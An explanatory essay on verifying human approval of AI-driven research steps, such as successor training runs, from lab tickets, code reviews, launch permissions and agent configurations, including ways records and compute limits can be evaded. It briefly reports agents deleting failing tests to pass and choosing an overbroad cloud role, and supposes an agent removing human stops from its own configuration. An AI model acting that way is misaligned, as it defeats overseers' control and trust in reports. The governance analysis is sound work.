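# Reconstructing human approval steps in AI-driven research from lab records

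## The rule to be checked and how an AI lab now does research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The systems propose experiments, write code, run it on large numbers of specialised chips, and work out from the results what to try next. A few years ago, people did nearly all of this work at the companies that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI systems now do a large part of it, and several groups have proposed international limits in response. Some of these would ban certain research outright. Others would let AI systems continue the work but require a person to authorise particular steps, above all a successor training run, which is a run meant to produce a model that replaces or surpasses the one helping to build it. Governments that do not trust each other would want to check compliance with such a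 rule, and a lab's own records of who agreed to what are an obvious source of evidence.

### The Beijing statement

The best-known version of the rule comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023, and it had held its fifth meeting by 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" for AI development. Under the first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...".

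A second sentence extends the rule to new AI systems of similar or greater abilities, as well as exact copies. This matters because developers usually get a better model by training a new one rather than by having the old one rewrite itself. Under the Beijing wording, an AI system that builds its own successor counts as improving itself.

Read strictly, the clause sets two conditions, approval and assistance, but it gives no test for either. A person who agrees to a run that software designed, coded and started has given approval, but it is hard to say what assistance that person gave. Approval is at least a decision someone makes at a particular time, so it can leave a record with a name and a date. Assistance could be anything from choosing the research problem to restarting a crashed machine.

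The statement has no legal force. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the meeting, and the officials expressed enthusiasm. Their response did not commit anyone to anything. Whether the rule is a good one is a separate question.

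### Proposals to send inspectors

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation in Berkeley that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total. A lab would need the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could carry out smaller runs freely. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit.

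The approval in the middle band would come from outside the lab, whereas the lab's own chief scientist could presumably satisfy the Beijing rule. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, since these let a lab get a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Counting operations is a fairly well-defined problem. Checking what researchers are up to is a much messier one, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that might help, from whistleblower rewards to search warrants. An inspector, in his usage, is an employee of the verification authority who carries out specific monitoring or inspection tasks. Several of the mechanisms would put inspectors close to the records of a lab that has declared itself:

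- full-time auditors on the premises, like the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978
- AI systems that screen code, experiment logs and research documents for prohibited work
- registration and review of research plans in advance
- record-keeping, with disclosure on request
- periodic signed statements from several employees in different divisions that no prohibited research is under way

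Scher warns that some of the 28 are not ready for use, and he leaves open which research an agreement should restrict. He also expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement starts. If he is right, an inspector will learn little from finding out who wrote a piece of code, and it will matter more who allowed it to run.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) relies most heavily on internal records. It proposes whole-lab inspection, which would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies with read-only access to internal messages, worklogs, code and data on chip use. Labs already log their experiments and computing use, so on this view giving inspectors access is mostly a matter of granting permissions. Inspectors could then look first at the work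 using the most computing power, limit how long AI systems work alone, and prevent those systems from starting training runs or authorising new deployments.

An inspector with read-only access can see that an AI system started a run but cannot stop one. Somebody at the lab would have to build a block on runs, and the inspector would confirm that the block exists and that a person lifted it each time. How much access the inspector would need for this is disputed.

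None of these proposals is in force. No government has signed the draft agreement, and no verification authority employs inspectors of this kind. The nearest equivalent is voluntary. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

### One idea's way through a lab

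An inspector's findings would depend on how the lab does its work, which has changed quickly. The basic unit is now the agent, an AI model with tools that let it edit files, run programs, read the results and choose its next step, sometimes for hours without a person. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. (Claude is Anthropic's family of models.) Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by the same month interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

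The stages are easier to follow with a real research idea. *LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a popular recipe for language models in which the model runs some of its layers twice. Researchers and AI agents did the work together, and the team published the whole record of 482 training runs in 12 studies. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers after each batch of training data. Replacing the common optimiser AdamW with a newer one, Muon, improved an ordinary model 3.7 times as much as the entire recipe did. Suppose that a researcher or an AI agent at a large lab now suggests making the same swap in the next flagship model.

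**Proposal.** The suggestion becomes a ticket, an entry in a task-tracking system that records a request, its status and who changed that status. Tian and colleagues used "issues" on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Either a person or an agent may open the ticket. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project the company published in April 2026, in which agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A given experiment in that project may therefore have had no person behind it.

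**Code.** An agent then writes the change and saves it as one or more commits, each a recorded change to a set of files with an author and a time attached. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figure that, by November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's shared codebase. A human may contribute only a sentence or two of instruction at this stage.

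**Review.** The commits go into a pull request, a proposed code change held for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. A colleague used to read the work at this point. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, also Claude, now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. A person may read them too, and the lab's settings may or may not require it. The volume of output discourages human reading. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the code Claude produces, and Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

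One idea also rarely fits in one pull request. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) focuses on the "contribution", a piece of work with a single purpose that may take hundreds of commits or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. A reviewer who approves one part may not have seen what the parts do together. Merging code is also separate from running it, and the new optimiser can sit in the codebase for weeks before anyone trains a model with it.

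**Launch.** Training happens on a cluster, a large group of computers that work together. To use it, a person or program submits a job, which is a request to run certain code on a certain number of chips. Whoever submits the job needs launch permission, which a lab can give to agents as well as people. For instance, a lab might let agents start small jobs freely but hold large ones until a person approves them.

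The number of jobs explains why a lab would want such a split. Anthropic mentions a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and says Claude traced the fault in about two hours after an engineer gave it access to the cluster. A person probably could not decide on each of those jobs separately. Most experiments are also small. The largest models in the *LoopTitan* work used about half a billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on up to 24 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to roughly 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundredth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. Their training limits would not cover any of the 482 runs, but their restrictions on research might, depending on where negotiators drew the line.

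Small runs can undermine the purpose of an agreement. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the optimiser swap would have to work in bigger and more expensive tests before it reached the flagship. At some point the tests become expensive enough that a lab wants a person to decide whether to go ahead, for its own reasons.

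**Training.** The successor training run is the clearest case of a human approval step. Pistillo and colleagues report that chief executives, chief scientists, and safety and security committees still make the consequential go/no-go decisions at the leading labs. Once the run has started, agents can do parts of the work of watching it, catching faults and getting it back on course. If an agent restarts the run with different settings, the original approval may no longer cover what is running.

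**Internal use.** A lab usually uses a finished model internally before releasing it to the public. The new model powers the agents that open the next tickets and write the next code. This step matters as much for the Beijing rule as the training run, because the new model then helps carry out the research that produces later models. Pistillo and colleagues count internal deployment among the decisions whose effects could be severe or hard to reverse.

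Orchestration software connects the stages by assigning work to agents and passing results from one to the next. Its configuration sets what agents may do, in what order, and where they must stop for a person. If the configuration has a line requiring a stop before "launch", the optimiser idea waits there until somebody answers. If someone removes that line, the same idea can go from ticket to trained model without any human decision. An edit to a short settings file can therefore matter more than almost any single experiment, and an agent could commit that edit itself.

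In this sequence, thousands of agents each do a piece of the work, people take part at some points, and the result is a better model. No single act can be identified as an AI system improving itself, so the drafters of the Beijing rule would have to name the steps that need a person in order to apply the rule to this process.

### The automation scale

Labs and outside researchers now use a common scale to describe how much of this work AI does. The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. (O\*NET is a database of jobs and their component tasks that economists use to study automation in the United States.) Epoch AI broke a frontier lab's research workflow into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. Later reports call the ratings automation levels, AL0 to AL5.

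| Level | What the AI does | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing of value | The whole task |
| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The task, done much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Driving the work and reviewing all of it |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Making the calls and joining the pieces |
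| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervising, correcting course and approving outputs |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The step from AL3 to AL4 changes an inspector's job most. At AL3 people make decisions throughout a task, so ordinary records of the work, such as messages, edits and changes of plan, would show their involvement even if nobody had kept a formal approval. At AL4 people only supervise and approve. Most of the other evidence of their involvement becomes sparse, and the inspector has to rely almost entirely on the approval.

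It may not be able to, because "approves outputs" describes a decision made after the work, whereas the Beijing rule requires approval before a system can copy or improve itself. An engineer can approve an experiment's results in the morning even if no one approved its launch the night before. Bodkin and colleagues add that the definition of AL4 does not require the person to understand the output.

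KSL reported that, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and did none of it fully autonomously. The scale grades tasks, so these figures don't measure what share of important steps went ahead without a person. Epoch AI also calls its own ratings quite subjective. A lab could reach AL4 on nearly every task and still have its chief executive sign off each successor training run, while a lab at AL2, where people write most of the code, could let a script start large jobs overnight. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and deciding on it, which a lab can hand over to AI at different speeds. They judge that decision-making has been handed over the least, and think labs may soon begin to hand it over too.

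## What counts as human approval of a consequential action

The Beijing statement requires human approval but does not define it. A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* on a two-day workshop where 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking discussed the risks behind the red line. They did not define approval either, writing that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear" before going on to other recommendations. One is that labs should detect AI agents that start unauthorised training runs, but a lab cannot do that until it has decided what makes a run authorised.

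British data-protection law has a more detailed test. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision about someone counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data-protection regulator, explains the phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making whose consultation closed in May 2026. The person must review the decision while it can still change, have the authority to alter it, have suitable training, and take the relevant facts into account. They must do this for every decision, so occasional spot checks do not count, and neither does having designed the system. The guidance was written for matters like credit, benefits and hiring, but most of its tests can also be used for approvals of training runs.

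### Six conditions

An approval here means a decision to let a specific action go ahead, made beforehand by a person with the power to refuse. If that person lacked the relevant information or didn't consider it, the approval was a rubber stamp rather than a real approval.

The cases below all involve the flagship training run with the new optimiser. An AI agent has prepared the run, and the lab's rules require the research director to approve it. Each case fails one condition and meets the others.

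**A person decided.** If an agent with access to the director's account reads the plan, checks it against the lab's policy and clicks "approve", that is not human approval, because no person made the decision. This holds even though the agent could have rejected the plan and may well have read it more carefully than the director would have.

**The person could have refused.** The director reads the plan and agrees to it. If she had refused, the software would have asked one colleague after another until somebody accepted, so her decision made no difference to whether the run went ahead. The ICO's requirement that the person have authority to alter the decision covers this case, at least formally. It is less useful when the director has that authority but knows that the chief executive has already promised the model to customers.

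**The approval covered the action that was taken.** If the director approves a training plan on Monday and the agent replaces a fifth of the training data before launching the run on Tuesday, she has not approved the run that took place. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval screen for AI agents designed for this problem. The screen shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from an independent record rather than the agent's description, and the system checks again if any of them change after the review. For a training run, the equivalent details would be the code version, data, settings and amount of compute.

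**The decision came before the action.** If an agent starts a training run at 2 a.m. and the director studies the plan and approves it at 9 a.m., the run began without her approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking only after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". A training run is a slightly less serious case because it lasts for weeks, and if the director objects at 9 a.m., only seven hours of computing are lost. Still, she probably finds it harder to halt a run that is under way than to decline to start one.

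**The person had the relevant information.** The request gives the cost, the start date and the number of chips, but not that the finished model will take over the lab's research agents. The director considers the request carefully and approves a successor run without knowing that it is one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the general problem that a person who answers "allow this action?" often cannot see what authority they are delegating.

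Hossain and colleagues measured how much approvers' decisions depend on the information they have. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an AI agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. In their main example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

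Each volunteer saw one of four screens. Volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests when they saw only a short description, 43% when they saw the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, arranged to show how the earlier steps led to the request, and approved 24%. The gain from rearranging the facts is uncertain because its statistical range includes zero. The volunteers were also unpaid, came from social media and judged office tasks, so the percentages will not transfer to a lab. But approval of legitimate requests fell only from 92% to 86%, so people with more information were mostly telling good requests from bad ones, not just refusing more often.

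**The person considered it.** The director may have a complete and accurate file but, because it is her sixtieth request of the afternoon, just scroll to the bottom and click. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve many prompts in a row stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Bodkin and colleagues would add comprehension as a seventh condition. They call approval of AI-written output without it meaningless, and a director can spend an hour on a plan and still misunderstand it. The definition here leaves comprehension out because an inspector can learn what someone understands only by questioning them. Consideration, by contrast, happens at a particular time and may leave traces.

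The traces are uneven. The table shows what an inspector could get from records alone, assuming that nobody has tampered with them.

| Condition | Can records prove that it failed? | Can records prove that it held? |
|---|---|---|
| A person decided | Yes, if the approval came from a login that only software uses | No. They identify an account, and someone or something else may have been using it |
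| The person could have refused | Yes, if the system had no way to reject the request | Only the formal power. Past refusals suggest that it was real |
| The decision concerned this action | Yes, if the version that ran differs from the approved one | Yes, if the two versions match |
| The decision came before the action | Yes, from the two times | Yes, from the two times |
| The person had the relevant information | Yes, if the request left out something essential | Only what the request contained. Whether it was accurate needs other evidence |
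| The person considered it | Sometimes, for instance if they approved a long plan without opening it | No. Time spent and questions asked are only suggestive |

An inspector can therefore determine from records alone whether the action matched the decision and which came first, provided that the ticket and the job log give exact times and identify the code version. For the other conditions, records can expose a bad approval more easily than they can prove a good one, so finding no fault in a lab's files shows only that the approvals might be real.

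### Five forms of authorisation

A lab runs too many jobs for a person to make this kind of decision about each one, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points instead. Labs therefore authorise work in several ways and may record all of them as "approved".

*Approval of each action* is the strictest form. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires it for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Before such a run, the lab hands over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or ask for changes.

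A *standing approval* covers a whole class of future actions, such as all runs below a compute limit. It records a decision made by a person on a known date, but not a decision about any particular run. Its value depends mostly on how narrow the class is. The Singapore document would relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, which is reasonable for the lab but would tend to widen the classes. After a few years, thousands of runs might trace back to one signature by someone who has since left the lab.

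An agent's permission to launch a job is even weaker evidence of human approval. The agent may be able to start a large job only because an administrator once gave it a broad role to save time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools distinguish between what an agent is technically allowed to do and what the user intended it to do.

*Delegated approval* means that a person with the power to approve passes that power on. If the chief scientist lets team leaders approve runs up to a certain size, a person still decides about each run, and the six conditions apply to the team leader. If the chief scientist passes the power to an AI reviewer, no person decides about any individual run, and the only human approval is the chief scientist's standing approval of whatever the reviewer lets through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models how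 human reviewers tire, would allow people to hand decisions to software only for chosen categories, and only if they can take the power back.

In a *veto window*, silence counts as consent. For example, an agent posts its plan on Friday evening, and the run starts on Saturday evening unless somebody objects. If nobody does, the record looks the same whether three senior researchers read the plan and liked it or all three were away. Changing one word in a configuration file may be enough to switch to the opposite default. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents inside companies, an action that nobody approves in time is cancelled or put on hold, so it goes ahead only if a person decides to allow it.

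*Ratification* is approval given after the action. Scher and colleagues use it for emergencies. The head of their treaty's technical body may change the compute limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the member governments on the executive council approve it. This works for a limit because the council can change it back. It works less well for a finished training run, because a director who refuses to ratify the run can keep the model out of use, but the lab still has it.

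Of these, only approval of each action by the responsible person or a human delegate meets the definition. An agreement could still accept a standing approval or a veto window for less important steps. The inspector would then need to count the forms of approval separately, because a lab that reports "98% approved" might mean any mixture of them.

### Direction, monitoring and accountability

People can also be heavily involved in research without approving anything. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines oversight as the extent to which people understand the AI research process and exercise informed control over it to get the results they want. Approval is one way to exercise that control, so oversight is the broader idea. An engineer who spends all day correcting an agent's experiments has a good deal of oversight, even if nobody approved the launch of those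 experiments. There can also be very little oversight when every launch is approved, for example if a director signs them all without understanding any of them.

Setting a goal is the easiest form of involvement to mistake for approval. If the director tells an agent to make the next model cheaper to run, the agent may conclude that this calls for a new optimiser, 50 test runs and a successor, none of which she decided on. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) draws on work that treats an agent's authority as limited and revocable, so a user's broad intention does not permit every later act.

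Monitoring has the opposite problem, since it begins once the action is under way. An engineer who watches a run and could stop it has power over it, but leaving it alone is not a decision to start it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who says the company is moving towards running hundreds or thousands of agents, most of them started by Claude, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". People working this way would give direction and later monitor the work, and an inspector might find no approvals in between.

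Accountability concerns who has to answer for the work. Bodkin and colleagues hold that whoever directed a contribution and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did. This is a sensible way to stop people from blaming the software, but it also means that a head of research can be accountable for a run she first heard about a week after it started. Her name in the "owner" field of a job record is therefore no evidence that she approved the run.

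Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and oversight, two of which directly concern approval. One is a list of what AI systems may do and how much human review, if any, each action needs. The list would cover actions such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive data. Labs that use agents have already had to make these choices, so they would only need to write them down. An inspector could use the list to work out where approvals ought to exist before looking for them. However, the list describes policy, and Chan and colleagues warn that practice may differ because a lab may grant exceptions easily or human approval "could be perfunctory".

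The other measure is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing compute between teams. Researchers would report whether AI produced the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes, and what oversight they had over the AI. A lab could add these questions to its existing sign-off for training runs, so that each approval came with an account of how the approver reached it. Chan and colleagues expect that some researchers would understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey relies on the people whose approvals are in doubt, and it is most useful to an inspector where it conflicts with other records.

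### Drawing the line for consequential actions

A consequential action is a step for which a rule requires human authorisation. The rule's drafters can identify such steps by their compute use, purpose or effect.

Compute is the easiest criterion to check, because a lab can estimate it before a run and an inspector can measure it afterwards. The limit of 10²² operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues corresponds to about a week on 16 H100s, a type of AI chip, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, so no lab would cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they use compute because no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A fixed compute limit also goes out of date. They cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If that trend continues, a model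 that takes 10²² operations to train now would take about 1.1 × 10²¹ in two years and need no approval. A compute limit also misses actions that use almost no compute, such as an edit to the orchestration configuration.

A rule based on purpose would cover any run meant to produce a successor, whatever its size. This comes closest to the concern in the Beijing statement. But the lab itself states the purpose on the form, and it can call the early stages of a successor an experiment. Scher and colleagues also use purpose to define exemptions, allowing a presumption of approval for some runs in areas such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. Such exemptions give labs a reason to describe their work in the exempt terms.

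The Beijing statement itself uses effect as the test, since it applies to new systems "of similar or greater abilities". So does British law, under which a decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. This test works well where people know the consequences in advance. *Authorization Architectures* would require fresh approval for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments, and that list would cover the edit to the configuration file. The test works badly for training runs, because the lab finds out what a model can do only after training it. The ICO's answer to a similar difficulty is to apply the safeguards to every case unless an organisation is confident that it can identify the significant ones. On a cluster with tens of thousands of jobs, that would bring back approval fatigue.

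A workable rule would probably combine a compute limit for training runs, a list of other actions chosen for their effects (such as internal deployment and changes to agents' permissions), and a requirement to declare successor runs of any size. The declaration requirement is the weakest of the three, but a false declaration at least gives the inspector a specific claim to disprove.

### Splitting a run

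A lab can avoid a compute limit that applies to each run separately by splitting a job into smaller runs. Suppose a rule requires approval for any run above *T* operations, and a job takes *C* operations. If the lab divides the job into *n* equal runs, each uses *C*/*n*, and none needs approval once *n* is greater than *C*/*T*. With *T* at 10²², a lab could do a job the size of DeepSeek-R1, roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, without approval by dividing it into a little over 400 runs.

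Four hundred small models each trained from scratch do not add up to a large one, but a lab can get more out of small runs in other ways. It can train in sequence, with each run continuing from the half-trained model that the last one saved, which gives much the same result as one long run. It can also train several specialist models separately and combine their parameters. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes such merging as a core part of the model's development, so an inspector could not treat merging as suspicious in itself. Or the lab can try hundreds of variations and keep the best. The other runs then leave no trace in the final model, even though the lab used them to choose it.

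*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares splitting up training runs to "structuring" in banking, where a customer breaks up a large sum to stay under a reporting limit. It says a single computing provider can detect split runs fairly easily because it sees all of a customer's activity. An inspector inside a lab would be in a similar position. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines a harder case, in which a developer trains on many clusters that are each too small to report.

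The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues blocks part of this by counting large searches over training settings as training runs and forbidding governments to scatter chips to escape monitoring. It does not define when successive runs count as one. A better rule would apply the limit to the total compute of every run that contributed to a model, and require approval before the run that would take the total past *T*. A lab that trained a model in successive runs, each just below the limit, would then need approval for the second run. Every small adjustment to an already large model would also exceed the limit, so the rule would need a separate allowance for additional training. The treaty has a similar provision, a limit of 10²³ for further training of models that predate the agreement.

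Asking a person to approve each small run would not solve the problem either if they see the runs one at a time. Hossain and colleagues tested volunteers with forbidden requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests when they had the full log, and they did no better with the specially arranged screen.

### Four hard cases

Suppose that the research director approves a compute budget each quarter, and an agent chooses which runs to launch within it. In the ICO draft's examples, a business that decides which payment cards to accept has made a human decision, even though a machine applies it to each customer, while a lettings platform that weighs up a tenant's history and ratings is making its own decisions. The agent resembles the lettings platform because it uses the latest results to judge what to try next. The director has given standing approval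 for the spending, but if one of the runs turns out to be a successor run, nobody has approved that run. If the budget had listed the run and its settings, she could have approved the spending and the run together.

An engineer may click once to have orchestration software launch 400 runs. The click can count as approval of all 400 if the engineer saw a plan listing them and the software followed it exactly. Often, though, the software chooses later runs based on earlier ones. The engineer could then have decided only about the runs that were already fixed, and the others depend on a standing approval. Depending on whether those later runs count as approved, the same click could give an approved share (the fraction of consequential actions for which an inspector can establish a human approval) of 100% or nearly zero. The fairest test seems to be whether the engineer could have read a description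 of the run when clicking. If the individual runs are too small to matter and only the whole search is consequential, one approval is enough, as long as it states the total compute.

In the third case, a director signs a memo recommending a successor run, and the AI that planned the run also wrote the memo. Her signature can still count as human approval. The ICO accepts that a manager has made a human decision if they review data from an automated clocking-in system and then decide to issue a warning. But a clocking-in system only reports times, whereas the AI argued for a conclusion and chose what to leave out of the memo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that a human in the loop helps only if they "can independently see into the loop". So the director needs some source besides the memo, such as raw test results, a log that the AI did not write or a colleague who has checked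 the plan. Without one, an inspector cannot treat the information condition as met, however long the director spent reading. The survey that Chan and colleagues propose would reveal many of these cases.

Finally, a flagship run crashes in its third week, and an agent restarts it from the last saved copy. If nothing has changed, this is still the run that the director approved. But suppose the agent also reduces the size of each training update to prevent another crash. Scher and colleagues would have the treaty's technical body approve a set of small changes before the run begins, and the lab would report each one when it makes it. Any other change would need a new decision. Doubling the training data or switching to a different optimiser would clearly fall outside the approved set. The inspector should compare the current settings with those the director originally approved, not just with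 those before the latest crash, because small permitted changes over fifty restarts can add up to a run that nobody agreed to.

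## What tickets, code reviews, launch permissions and agent configurations record

To compare a training run with what the research director approved, an inspector has to find evidence of both in the lab's tickets, code reviews, launch permissions and agent configurations.

Labs publish little about their internal systems, so the details below come from widely used products: GitHub for tickets and code review, Kubernetes (open-source software that runs jobs across many machines) for the cluster, and Claude Code for agents. Other tools use different names and defaults, but an inspector would still need to know what each entry contains and who can change it.

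### Tickets

A ticket for the flagship run would usually contain a description of the request, the names of the person who opened it and the person responsible for it, a status such as "awaiting approval", comments, and a history of changes. The history is the most useful part, and a good one gives the old value, new value, account and time for every change. If the director's account changed the status to "approved" at 3:10 p.m. on Monday and the run started on Tuesday, the decision came before the run.

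The description may be the only place where the lab wrote down why it wanted the run, so an inspector can check whether it includes the facts the director needed.

"Approved" on a ticket may mean that the director has agreed, or only that the finance department has found the money, depending on the team. Anyone who can edit a ticket can often change its status too, unless the lab restricts that step, so a project manager may have clicked "approved" after hearing that the director was happy. The inspector therefore needs to know which accounts could have made the change as well as which one did.

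Edits made after approval are easy to miss. If the director approves a request for 4,000 chips and the requester changes the number to 6,000 two hours later, anyone who opens the ticket sees an approved request for 6,000 chips. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a ticket's description, so an inspector could check the text the director saw. But people with write access can delete the contents of those versions, sometimes for a good reason, such as removing a password pasted by mistake.

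A lab can also change which fields its tickets contain. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists the administrative events that GitHub records and the data in each entry. If somebody deletes a field from a project board, which is a shared display of tickets, the entry gives the account and the time but not the name of the field. An inspector could not tell from the entry whether the deleted field was the one headed "approved by".

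### Code reviews

GitHub stores each review as a separate entry. According to GitHub's developer guide *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, each entry includes the reviewer's account, the verdict, any comments, the submission time and a commit identifier. The software computes this identifier from the commit's contents, so changing one character of code produces a different identifier, and an inspector can tell exactly which version of the code a review refers to. This is normally the newest version at the time, although someone who submits a review through a program can name an earlier one.

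An agent may add more code between a reviewer's approval and the merge. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that GitHub records the proposed changes as they stood at approval. For any branch (a line of development in its codebase), a lab can set GitHub to cancel the approval if those changes later differ. If the lab leaves this setting off, the approval stands. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that a developer can then get one version approved and push another.

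An inspector can check whether code changed after approval, without knowing the setting, by comparing the commit in the approval with the last commit before the merge. Suppose a colleague approves the new optimiser on Monday, and on Tuesday an agent adds a commit that changes how the model reads its data. The pull request still looks approved, but the two commit identifiers differ. Many such changes will be harmless, like a corrected spelling, so the inspector also has to read what changed.

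As a compromise for complicated changes, GitHub lets a lab require approval of the latest commits from someone other than the person who added them, while keeping older approvals. A pull request with three approvals may then have only one that covers the merged code.

The lab can set how many approvals a code change needs. It can also require approval from code owners, the people or teams responsible for the part of the codebase being changed. If the director's team owns the files that launch large runs, a missing approval from that team is a clear warning. But the list of owners is also a file in the codebase, and someone may have edited it shortly before the change.

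By default, GitHub's branch protection rules don't apply to administrators, but a lab can extend them to everyone. If a reviewer has asked for changes and is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection, unless the lab limits who may do so. When an administrator overrides a rule, GitHub's audit log records the account, the branch, the reasons, and the state before and after. An inspector should probably ask for the records of these overrides first, because the list is likely to be short and every entry is a case where the normal process did not apply.

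**Status checks.** Some labs may record a sign-off as a status check, a result that other software attaches to a commit. GitHub accepts "successful", "skipped" or "neutral" as good enough to merge, so a green mark beside "safety sign-off" could mean that the check never ran. Any person or program with write access can set the result, unless the lab specifies which app it must come from.

Automated test results can mislead in a similar way. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that agents sometimes get past failing tests by removing them, so "all tests passed" covers only the tests that existed at that moment. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an agent, so an inspector also has to check whether an approval came from a person.

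A reviewer's comments may show what they looked at. GitHub doesn't let anyone delete a submitted review, but it allows edits to the text, and in GitHub's sample response to such an edit, the submission time stays the same. So an inspector who reads "I checked the compute estimate" can't assume that the reviewer wrote it before the merge.

Because merging code is separate from training a model with it, even a careful code review does not count as approval of a training run. A lab can also set GitHub to merge a change automatically once it meets all the requirements, so the approval may be the last thing a person does before the merge.

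### Launch permissions

A job cannot start unless the cluster accepts it, whatever the tickets and reviews contain. In Kubernetes, a role lists what its holders may do, such as creating jobs, and a binding gives that role to particular people, groups or service accounts (logins for software). An inspector who reads both can list every account that could have started the flagship run. The binding does not include who granted the role or why, so the inspector has to find that in a log or a ticket.

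Such lists grow when someone grants a broad role to solve a narrow problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that was tasked with setting up read-only access to billing data. It chose a role with full control over the cloud account, and an automated check caught the mismatch. Without that check, a login meant for reading billing data might also have been able to start training runs.

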